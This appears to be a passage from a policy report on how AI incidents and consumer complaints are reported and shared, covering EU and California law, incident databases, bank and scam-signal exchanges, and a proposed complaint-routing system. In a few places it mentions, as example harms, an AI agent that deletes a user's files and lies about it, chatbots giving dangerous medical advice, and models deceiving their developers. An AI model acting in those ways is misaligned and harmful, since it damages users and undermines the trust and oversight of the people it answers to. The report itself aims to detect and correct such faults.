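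According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule would be valuable for chatbots because companies can change them overnight. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

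Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template, which includes a statement that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

California's deadlines are similar, but its threshold is far higher. Its law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller numbers of injuries count only if they result from stolen model weights or a loss of control.

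### The EU's delayed start

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't bind any company yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their providers' duties. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

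The Omnibus did not change Article 73's own start date, but it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. That group includes every high-risk system on sale today. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the reporting duty as having applied since August to AI in some regulated products, which seems to conflict with the exemption.

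The exemption could also last longer than the delay. A lender's credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could stay outside the reporting duty for years if its design doesn't change. How long it stays exempt will depend largely on how big a software update has to be to count as a significant change.

Companies also lack final instructions. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 but published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), that September. Several examples in the draft are still blank, and the Commission does not appear to have finished it.

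### Three harms under each law

The table applies the laws to three harms as if all the duties were already in full effect.

| Harm | Article 73 | Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens one user's delusions | Only if the chatbot is high-risk | Possibly | No |
| A cloned-voice scam costs a victim $20,000 | No | Unlikely | No |
| An AI agent deletes a customer's files | Only if the agent is high-risk | Possibly, if the loss is severe | Almost certainly not |

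The delusions could meet the EU's threshold for serious harm. The European Commission's draft includes any psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning and any condition that requires a hospital stay. But a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. Article 55 might apply if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models. The developer would still have to conclude that the user would probably not have become so ill without the chatbot, which is hard to show even with the full conversation.

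The lithium case shows how a clear injury can go unreported under these rules. The man went to hospital, so the harm is serious enough to qualify. If the wellness app isn't a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk, and its maker has nothing to report under Article 73. If it is a high-risk medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and its maker reports injuries under the separate rules for medical devices. Article 55 could still apply to the model's developer, but only if the model is capable enough and the developer finds out what happened.

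The $20,000 scam falls outside the reporting rules for different reasons. Voice-cloning tools aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and few are likely to run on a model with systemic risk. It's also unclear whether stolen savings count as "harm to property". The draft mostly discusses damaged objects, with tests such as whether the owner can still use the object and whether the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price. It also mentions the effect on a person's livelihood, which would favor counting the theft if the victim lost everything.

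The file deletion is the clearest malfunction of the three, since the agent did something its user never wanted. Even so, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The draft's property tests are also hard to apply to family photographs, which have no purchase price.

California's law covers some deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. But Sidhu and colleagues explain that the model must deceive its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This would not include an agent wiping a customer's drive and lying to the customer about it.

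Most consumer harm is excluded because it happens to one person at a time, through an ordinary product. It is uncertain whether many small harms add up to a serious one. The draft tells companies to consider the scale of harm, but they don't have to report a widespread breach of EU law under Article 73 unless it is also a serious incident.

Even a reportable harm may go unreported, because the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of it. A complaint to the FTC like the Utah mother's doesn't inform the company unless someone passes it on. An agency or support group could therefore start the reporting deadlines running by sending the company the conversation and the hospital dates.

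### Where consumer agencies fit

None of these laws names consumer agencies as direct recipients of companies' reports. Under Article 73, the national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. A country could choose its consumer authority as a market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't require this.

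The Omnibus moved some reporting further from where the harm occurred. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, which must then inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The provision doesn't mention the country where the victim lives.

Consumer agencies, like anyone else, can file a complaint under the Act. The European Parliament and Council have now clarified that the AI Office can use its powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. If a market surveillance authority gives good reasons to suspect a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

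It is harder for a consumer agency to get information from AI regulators. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those that handle discrimination, can ask market surveillance authorities for documents they need, but a consumer agency would have to show that it counts as such a body. Information the AI Office collects with its investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the Office couldn't simply hand it over for a consumer-law case. The Office must publish its decisions against companies, but it doesn't have to publish the incident reports.

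Since 2 December 2026, an EU rule has barred providers from offering an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that people report. If a company received a thousand complaints like those about Grok and changed nothing, the complaints would be evidence that it had broken the rule.

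California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same office that receives developers' reports. The state attorney general, who also enforces consumer law, can take companies to court for failing to report. But the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. The FTC, the CFPB and IC3 have no formal role in the system.

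### Public databases and the OECD framework

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions before publishing them. It accepts near misses and doesn't require the product to be high-risk, so all three harms above would qualify. The sister of the man on lithium could submit his case there the same day she complained to the FTC, but nobody at the app's company would have to read it.

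The OECD's monitor instead searches news reports for incidents, so it would miss the lithium case unless a journalist wrote about it. The OECD also has a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. If agencies in different countries collected the same items, their records could be combined. The Commission says it wants to align EU reporting with the framework where possible, but the framework doesn't oblige any company to report.

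Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. They found five recurring problems:

- Even AI researchers often didn't know that the forms existed or which one to use.
- The forms differed in what they accepted and how they classified it.
- They collected inconsistent information, with between seven and 53 fields, and often omitted details that a developer would need.
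- Recipients rarely shared reports with every company affected, so one person might have to fill in several forms.
- Few forms warned people about evidence that is illegal to possess, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or how the person had accessed it. Developers said they needed both, because people can use the same model on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. The FTC's form seems to have the same gap, but the gap is more surprising in this study's forms because they were designed for AI.

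Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, to fix these problems. It first asks whether harm has occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required. The user can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

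FLARE-AI looks useful for researchers, but it's unclear how well it would work for consumers. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which was a consumer protection agency or a bank. Security researchers tested early versions with flaws they had already found. This helped improve the questions, for example by adding "unknown" as an answer, but it doesn't show whether the form increases reporting. FLARE-AI also doesn't produce the reports that regulators require. An obvious next step would be a version that could send a copy of the completed form to the FTC or a national consumer authority.

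### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It describes reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table compares Article 73 with the AI Incident Database on those dimensions.

| Dimension | Article 73 | AI Incident Database |
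|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability and early warning | Learning from failures |
| Who reports to whom | Companies to regulators | Anyone to an independent database |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety, rights and security |
| How far the harm has gone | Serious harm has occurred | Harm or near harm |
| Enforcement | Required by law | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The authority knows the company | The person may stay anonymous |
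| What follows | Investigation and possible orders | Publication |

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that companies often don't report incidents voluntarily. Aviation's voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when American railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they seem more likely to behave like the railways.

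Some evidence also suggests that mandates protect consumers. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, even when the thieves also took the key. Closing that loophole was associated with a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches. Companies may have improved their security because they no longer expected to keep breaches quiet.

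Companies also exploit vague definitions. When American regulators asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some manufacturers denied that the problems were defects, including one that later recalled cars for the same problem. An AI company could similarly argue that a dangerous answer was a "user experience issue", or that the user would have become ill anyway.

Voluntary reports from the public can reveal problems that a company doesn't know about or would rather not report. But most people who report a problem tell the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% of those who reported them told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. This fits the FTC's fraud surveys and suggests that a good reporting button inside the chatbot would collect far more cases than a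 public database. China already requires companies that offer generative AI to give users a way to report problems. A law could combine both approaches by requiring companies to accept users' reports and pass serious ones to a regulator.

### Fear of liability

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Some firms respond to the fear of lawsuits by writing less down, which leaves investigators with worse evidence than if there had been no reporting duty.

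Aviation separates learning from punishment. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system and removes identifying details from reports. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to penalise the people who filed them. Wei and Heim note that few systems try to serve both goals, because the prospect of fines discourages candour.

Full immunity would protect AI companies too much. If OpenAI could have protected its records of more than 80 losses of control just by reporting them, California would have had much less to use in court. A better compromise would protect the report itself but leave the logs and internal messages open to subpoena. The secrecy rule for banks' suspicious activity reports makes a similar distinction.

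### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. A reporting system that covers only serious harm therefore misses most of the warnings.

For example, the talking bear Kumma's advice is not known to have hurt a child, so there was no serious incident to report. None of OpenAI's losses of control is known to have caused a death or injury, so most would not have to be reported under California's law either. A few might qualify under its clause on deception, but for the rest, the law would require a report only after a similar failure injured someone.

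A chatbot developer could report monthly totals for a few defined faults, such as advice to stop a prescribed medicine, instead of filing a separate report on each conversation. It could include the number of relevant conversations and a sample with personal details removed. Separate reports would overwhelm regulators, which is the usual objection to these laws and a serious one for chatbots. The estimate of four million harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025 would mean about 11,000 reports a day on that subject alone. With monthly figures, a regulator could see a fault becoming more common before anyone had gone to hospital, and it would have the exposure figures that complaint databases lack.

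## Sharing data between agencies, banks and AI companies

Even with monthly totals from every chatbot developer, a regulator wouldn't know which users had ended up in hospital. Families, doctors and complaint agencies may know that, while the developer has the conversations. Fraud investigators face a similar problem because a scam can begin with an advertisement on one platform, continue on a messaging app and end with a bank transfer. The table compares three of the ways they can combine what each company knows.

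| | Section 314(b), United States | Scams Prevention Framework, Australia | Global Signal Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Financial institutions that register | Banks, telephone companies and some online platforms, once the government designates them | Accredited companies and government agencies |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes | No |
| What they share | Details of suspected money laundering or fraud, including personal data | Intelligence about suspected scams | Signals such as scam web addresses |
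| Speed | Real-time sharing allowed | Depends on detailed rules | Real time |
| Published results | Few | None found | Mostly anecdotes |
| AI developers | Not eligible | Not covered as such | Google, Meta and Microsoft, but apparently not OpenAI or Anthropic |

### What American banks may tell one another

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions warn one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Those that register and follow the rules get a "safe harbor" from liability for sharing.

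The bank of the woman who wired $9,000 to the fake grandson can ask the receiving bank about the account that received the money. The receiving bank might reply that four other people sent money there the same week. In June 2026 FinCEN made such exchanges easier to justify with a new fact sheet on its Section 314(b) information-sharing program. The fact sheet clearly includes fraud in the program, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, and Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it allows sharing in real time. A bank can also warn another bank that has no known connection to the suspect, as McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains. The second bank can then refuse to open an account for the suspect.

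Some evidence suggests that this kind of cooperation works. GCFFC's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime* summarises a survey of 15 sharing platforms in several countries. When a police case prompted American institutions to investigate together, they identified about five times as many subjects on average. But a subject is only a person of interest, and cases that justify a joint investigation may have more people to find anyway.

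Banks could use section 314(b) to compare forged identity documents. If five banks received driving licences with the same odd flaw in the photograph, they could reasonably suspect that one image generator made them all. They would then have trouble alerting the company that developed it. Under the regulation, published in the eCFR, an association that shares information this way must consist entirely of financial institutions. An AI developer can't join, and a bank that sent it the licences would be outside the safe harbor.

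Section 314(b) also doesn't cover errors unrelated to money laundering or terrorist financing, such as a bank's chatbot wrongly telling a borrower that she could skip a payment. Even if ten banks had bought that chatbot from the same supplier, they couldn't rely on the section to share reports of the error.

### Australia's legal duties

Australia's Parliament made cooperation compulsory in February 2025, when it passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act. Once the government designates an industry, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. They must also report intelligence about scams to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and give victims a way to complain. The government chose to start with banks, telephone companies, and online platforms for social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. Penalties for the worst breaches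 can exceed A$50 million.

The Act deals sensibly with false accusations. A company that blocks a suspicious account or website while it investigates has protection from lawsuits for up to 28 days. The block must be proportionate, and the company must promptly reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong.

Making chatbots or voice-cloning tools doesn't by itself place a company in any of those industries, though the government could designate more. Even then, the framework would include only some of the evidence about AI failures, because it covers attempts to deceive people. It would include the fake grandson's call but not the wellness app's advice to stop taking lithium.

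### The Global Signal Exchange

The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) is a clearing house for signs of scams, such as the addresses of fraudulent websites. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the British group Oxford Information Labs founded it in 2024, according to Identity Week. Microsoft and Meta were among the next large companies to join (DNS Research Federation, *Microsoft, Meta and others join the Global Signal Exchange (GSE)*, 2025). Singapore's government technology agency became the first government member in September 2025 and agreed to exchange signals about scam websites (GovTech Singapore, *First government agency to join the GSE*, 2025).

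One member might share the web address of a fake trading platform, and others could then look for it in advertisements, messages or payments. Members choose what to share and with whom. *Confronting Scams at Scale* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) suggests that a cautious bank could begin with web addresses, which are less sensitive than customer records.

The exchange held over 320 million signals in July 2025, according to Identity Week, and 1.2 billion by June 2026, according to Tarre (2026) in *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model*. These totals count the signals members submitted, not how many scams they stopped. Taylor and Taylor, who co-founded the exchange, report that one platform used a handful of signals to find a network with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and thousands of cloned websites. They don't name the platform or estimate how much money this saved. The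 exchange has since added a tool that lets members send feedback in bulk, which could eventually show what share of signals were useful.

Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveyed 12 private exchanges operating in the United States and found no standard way to compare their results. Some companies had paid to join and then shared nothing, often because of legal worries. The institute also lists the data that the exchanges hold, including telephone numbers, bank accounts, transaction details and cryptocurrency addresses, but nothing on the list identifies an AI product or model.

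### Which AI companies take part

According to Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, no company that develops AI models belongs to any of the 37 fraud-sharing platforms in a 2026 survey. That can't be literally true if the platforms included the Global Signal Exchange, which the survey praised as a model, because Google co-founded the exchange and also develops Gemini. Maxwell probably means companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI. It is unclear whether Google shares anything it learns from Gemini conversations with the exchange, or only signals from services such as search and advertising.

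OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025) last December. In March, it signed an industry accord on scams with Google, Meta, Microsoft and seven other companies, according to *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026). The signatories promised to share intelligence, but the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes the accord as voluntary. OpenAI also helped launch Scam.org, a website where people can check suspicious messages. The alliance plans to let people report scams there too and to feed the reports into the Global Signal Exchange.

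OpenAI also exchanges leads privately with other companies. After WhatsApp's tip led it to the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI shared further signals with industry partners and the authorities. Such exchanges can work well between large companies whose investigators know one another, but a small bank has no obvious way to take part. In 2025 Anthropic joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a cross-company body that deals with terrorist content, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). AI developers can evidently join such groups when they want to.

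An AI developer could start by sharing the addresses of fake trading platforms that appear in scammers' prompts, which would reveal little about anyone's conversation. Many users who paste in a scam address are potential victims asking for advice, so the developer would have to be careful about whom it accused. It could safely share the address once its investigators had confirmed the scam, but it shouldn't share details of every account that mentioned it.

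### Existing proposals for complaints and incidents

Section 314(b), the Australian framework and the Global Signal Exchange all deal with suspected crime. For complaints about faulty products, the most detailed American proposal is a single national portal. Meyer (2025), in *Complaints.gov*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, counts at least 176 federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints, each with its own system. Meyer, a former chief technologist at both the CFPB and the FTC, would build the portal in stages:

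1. A simple website directs people to the right agency. Someone in Alabama with a rejected insurance claim would go to the state's insurance regulator.
2. Agencies connect their own forms to a shared system, so a complaint to a state attorney general still looks local.
3. People can also file and follow complaints on the portal, which sends each one to the company and the regulator.

Companies would reply through the portal, much as they do at the CFPB, and the public could search complaints with personal details removed. Meyer shows that searches can reveal AI problems that complaint forms don't ask about. No form asked about chatbots in 2023, but a search of CFPB narratives for the word "human" returned complaints from many people stuck in automated customer service. One person had tried 19 times in two days to reach somebody who could help.

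Meyer writes that of the 176 systems, only the CFPB's publishes individual complaints or gives companies a systematic way to reply. This seems to overlook SaferProducts.gov, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission has run since 2011. The commission sends a report of a dangerous product to its manufacturer, normally within five business days, and publishes it about two weeks later with any comment the manufacturer adds. It accepts reports of risks of injury as well as actual injuries. A parent could report Kumma, the talking bear, but a chatbot on a website would probably fall outside the commission's authority.

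There is no public sign that Congress or the General Services Administration, which Meyer proposed as the host, has begun to build Complaints.gov. The CFPB, the proposal's main model, has since made complaints harder to file and stopped publishing new narratives.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't punish companies. Members that let the hub share their incidents, with sensitive details removed, would get earlier or fuller access to other members' incidents. This is a good way to discourage companies from joining without contributing. Congress does not appear to have created the hub.

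Neither proposal would collect enough data about ordinary use to show how common a fault is. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments link incident reports to usage data, such as how many people use an AI product for therapy or medical questions. They suggest that governments first ask companies to share these figures voluntarily, then require them by law if necessary. Britain has precedents for both approaches. Its statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. OpenAI's figures on users in distress show that a developer can produce such numbers, but no government appears to collect them routinely from every major developer.

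Stein and colleagues also warn that some requests could backfire. If a company must publish how many accounts it closes for misuse, it may look less hard for misuse. Donated chat logs are informative, but people willing to donate them may use chatbots differently from everyone else.

### A minimum record

These parts could be combined into a system for detecting AI failures. It would start with a short record that every complaint agency, hotline and company support desk could collect. The table shows this record filled in for the man on lithium.

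| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The wellness app, on a phone | Identifies the company with the logs |
| Model and version, if known | Unknown | Connects complaints about different products |
| Date and time | 3 March, about 10 pm | Narrows the search and shows which version was running |
| Conversation identifier | A code copied from the app | Finds the exact exchange |
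| Harm or near miss | Stopped lithium, in hospital five weeks later | Shows how urgent the case is |
| Consent | Who may read the conversation, and for what purpose | Lets the company disclose it lawfully |

The form should require only the product, the approximate date and the harm. People rarely know which model they used, and "unknown" is better than a name supplied by the chatbot, which may be wrong. Few people would know where to find a conversation identifier either, so companies should add a button that copies one. Until they do, a screenshot would often be enough, if the form accepts attachments.

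For a scam, the same form would ask for any recording and for the details that fraud hotlines already collect, such as telephone numbers and bank accounts. American agencies could make these changes without Congress, although federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office to add questions to a public form.

### Sending the record to the developer

The agency would first send the record to the company named in it, as the CFPB does. That company would have a few days to identify the supplier of its model and pass the record on. Telephone companies already trace illegal robocalls in a similar way. An industry group asks the company that delivered a call which company it came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Federal rules give each company 24 hours to answer.

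The two AI companies would then have 15 days to give a first answer to five questions:

- Did the conversation happen as described?
- Which model version and safeguards were in use?
- Does the fault recur when staff repeat the prompt?
- In how many other conversations did it appear, and out of how many on that subject?
- What have the companies changed?

The fourth question matters most for early detection because answering it shows how often the problem described in a complaint occurs. Stein and colleagues recommend this kind of link between incident and usage data. A report of immediate danger, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to kill themselves that night, would need an answer within hours.

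Some companies will worry that honest answers will help people sue them. As with incident reports, a law could protect the answers but not the underlying logs.

### Preserving logs without warning a suspect

The agency should ask the companies to preserve the relevant logs on the day it receives a complaint, because fifteen days is too long to wait before saving the evidence. American agencies may already be able to require this. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a government body can require certain communication and computing services to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks a court order or other legal process. The law probably covers at least some chatbots, but Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind.

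The same law restricts what companies may disclose to the government, and a user's consent can lift some of those restrictions. The agency can have a conversation saved first and ask for consent later, because saving it doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it. That would help in cases like the Utah mother's, where the user may not think anything is wrong.

A preservation request could also alert a dishonest company to an investigation. But if every complaint automatically triggered a request, the company could not infer the agency's plans from receiving one. Investigators would still need the option to hold back a record, for example if they suspected the company itself was running a scam. They should have to renew that decision every few weeks, because other users may be getting the same dangerous advice in the meantime.

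### The lithium complaint

The man's sister could fill in the record in about ten minutes. Currently, the FTC would accept her typed account but not her screenshots, and the complaint would go into Consumer Sentinel, where it might go unnoticed unless an investigator searched for the app. In the proposed system, the app's maker would get a preservation request the same day, which matters because her brother might delete the conversation out of embarrassment.

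If the brother refuses to let an agency read the conversation, or is too ill to decide, the companies can still check their own logs and correct the fault. They could tell the agency, without quoting him, that they had confirmed dangerous advice, but they shouldn't send his sister anything she hasn't already seen.

Three days later the app's maker names its model supplier. An American agency would currently need a civil investigative demand to be sure of getting that name. The model's developer then repeats the question, gets the same bad advice and searches for similar answers in the logs it can access. If the app's maker or a separate hosting company holds the logs, that company would have to search them instead.

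Meanwhile, a copy of the record goes to a body that compares complaints across companies. Suppose it finds that ten wellness apps, each with a million users, run on the same model. By the earlier arithmetic, complaints about one app would have a 21% chance of revealing an update that doubled the harm, while complaints about all ten together would have a more than 90% chance. No American agency routinely groups complaints this way, because none appears to collect the names of model suppliers.

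Either NIST or the FTC could do this analysis. Companies would probably answer NIST more openly, but the FTC already has the complaints and can take action against a company that ignores them. It would be reasonable for the FTC to keep the complaints and share them, without names, with analysts at NIST.

The last step is to tell the sister what happened, which the FTC does not normally do. A useful reply might say that the developer had confirmed the fault, found 340 similar answers and changed the model on 2 May. She could then warn other families, or report the app again if it was still giving the same advice.

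### The cloned-voice report

The woman who paid the fake bail can't name a product or provide a conversation identifier. Her record would contain the caller's number, the time, the words she remembers, the account that received the $9,000 and possibly a voicemail.

Today's system handles the payment fairly well. Her bank can contact the receiving bank under section 314(b), and IC3 may be able to get the money frozen. But there is no AI company to send the report to, so the search for a failed safeguard usually stops. IC3 also won't accept the voicemail with her complaint.

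In the proposed system, analysts would send the voicemail to voice-cloning companies that had agreed to check such recordings. Some companies can already do this. ElevenLabs, for example, has offered a tool since 2023 that estimates whether its own software produced a clip. Companies that turn typed text into speech may also have kept the scripts, which they could search for the grandson's name near the word "bail".

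These checks could easily identify the wrong company. Suppose each of 20 companies has a detector that wrongly identifies 1% of other companies' clips as its own company's. The chance of at least one false match for a given voicemail is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A match should therefore only prompt the company to look for an account that generated those words before the call. Nobody should attribute the voicemail to the company unless it finds such an account.

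If the company does find the account, it can see how the criminal got past its consent check and read the other scripts the criminal wrote. Some of these may include the names of people who haven't reported anything or haven't yet received a call. The company could warn those it can identify and send the account's payment details to the police, which no bank or hotline could do alone.

The search will often find nothing, because the caller left no recording, used an open model or was just a good mimic. The record would still help investigators trace the money and should be kept in case a later report matches it.

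### What needs a new law, and what it might cost

Much of this could begin with changes to forms and voluntary agreements.

| Step | How it could start now | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the minimum record | Changed form | Nothing |
| Send it to the company | Changed procedure and an agreement with large AI companies | A binding deadline for companies that don't already have one |
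| Identify the model's developer | Contracts between developers and deployers | A duty to name the supplier without a formal investigation |
| Preserve the logs | Requests, and existing law where it applies | A clear duty for all chatbot companies |
| Compare complaints across companies | Agreements between agencies | Compulsory usage data from every major developer |
| Reply to the person who complained | Changed procedure | Nothing |
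| Share scam signals with AI developers | Membership of the Global Signal Exchange | Legal protection like section 314(b)'s |

These labels are for the United States. Sharing across borders is harder because countries have different privacy laws and classify fraud differently. A common record would solve the classification problem but not the legal one. In the survey Maxwell describes, 91% of platforms called cross-border sharing very important or essential, but most reported no significant cooperation with foreign platforms.

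Answering complaints at current volumes would cost a large developer very little. The 200 complaints about ChatGPT that WIRED reported on arrived over 32 months, or about six a month. If better forms and in-app buttons produced a thousand times as many, OpenAI would get about 200 a day. Bulk filers could push the number much higher, so agencies would have to check that complaints came from real people and group duplicates before forwarding them.

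A small wellness app might struggle to answer even a few complaints within 15 days. It could get more time if it preserved the logs and named its supplier immediately.

The government's costs are less certain. Croxton and colleagues estimate $10 million to $25 million a year for their hub, based loosely on the budgets of two other federal programs. Meyer gives no figure for Complaints.gov but expects savings from retiring old systems to offset some of the cost. A pilot would be much cheaper than either. The FTC could add the minimum record to its form and agree on deadlines with three or four large developers. After a year, it could publish how many complaints led to a confirmed fault, how long the developers took to answer, and how many of the faults they already knew about.
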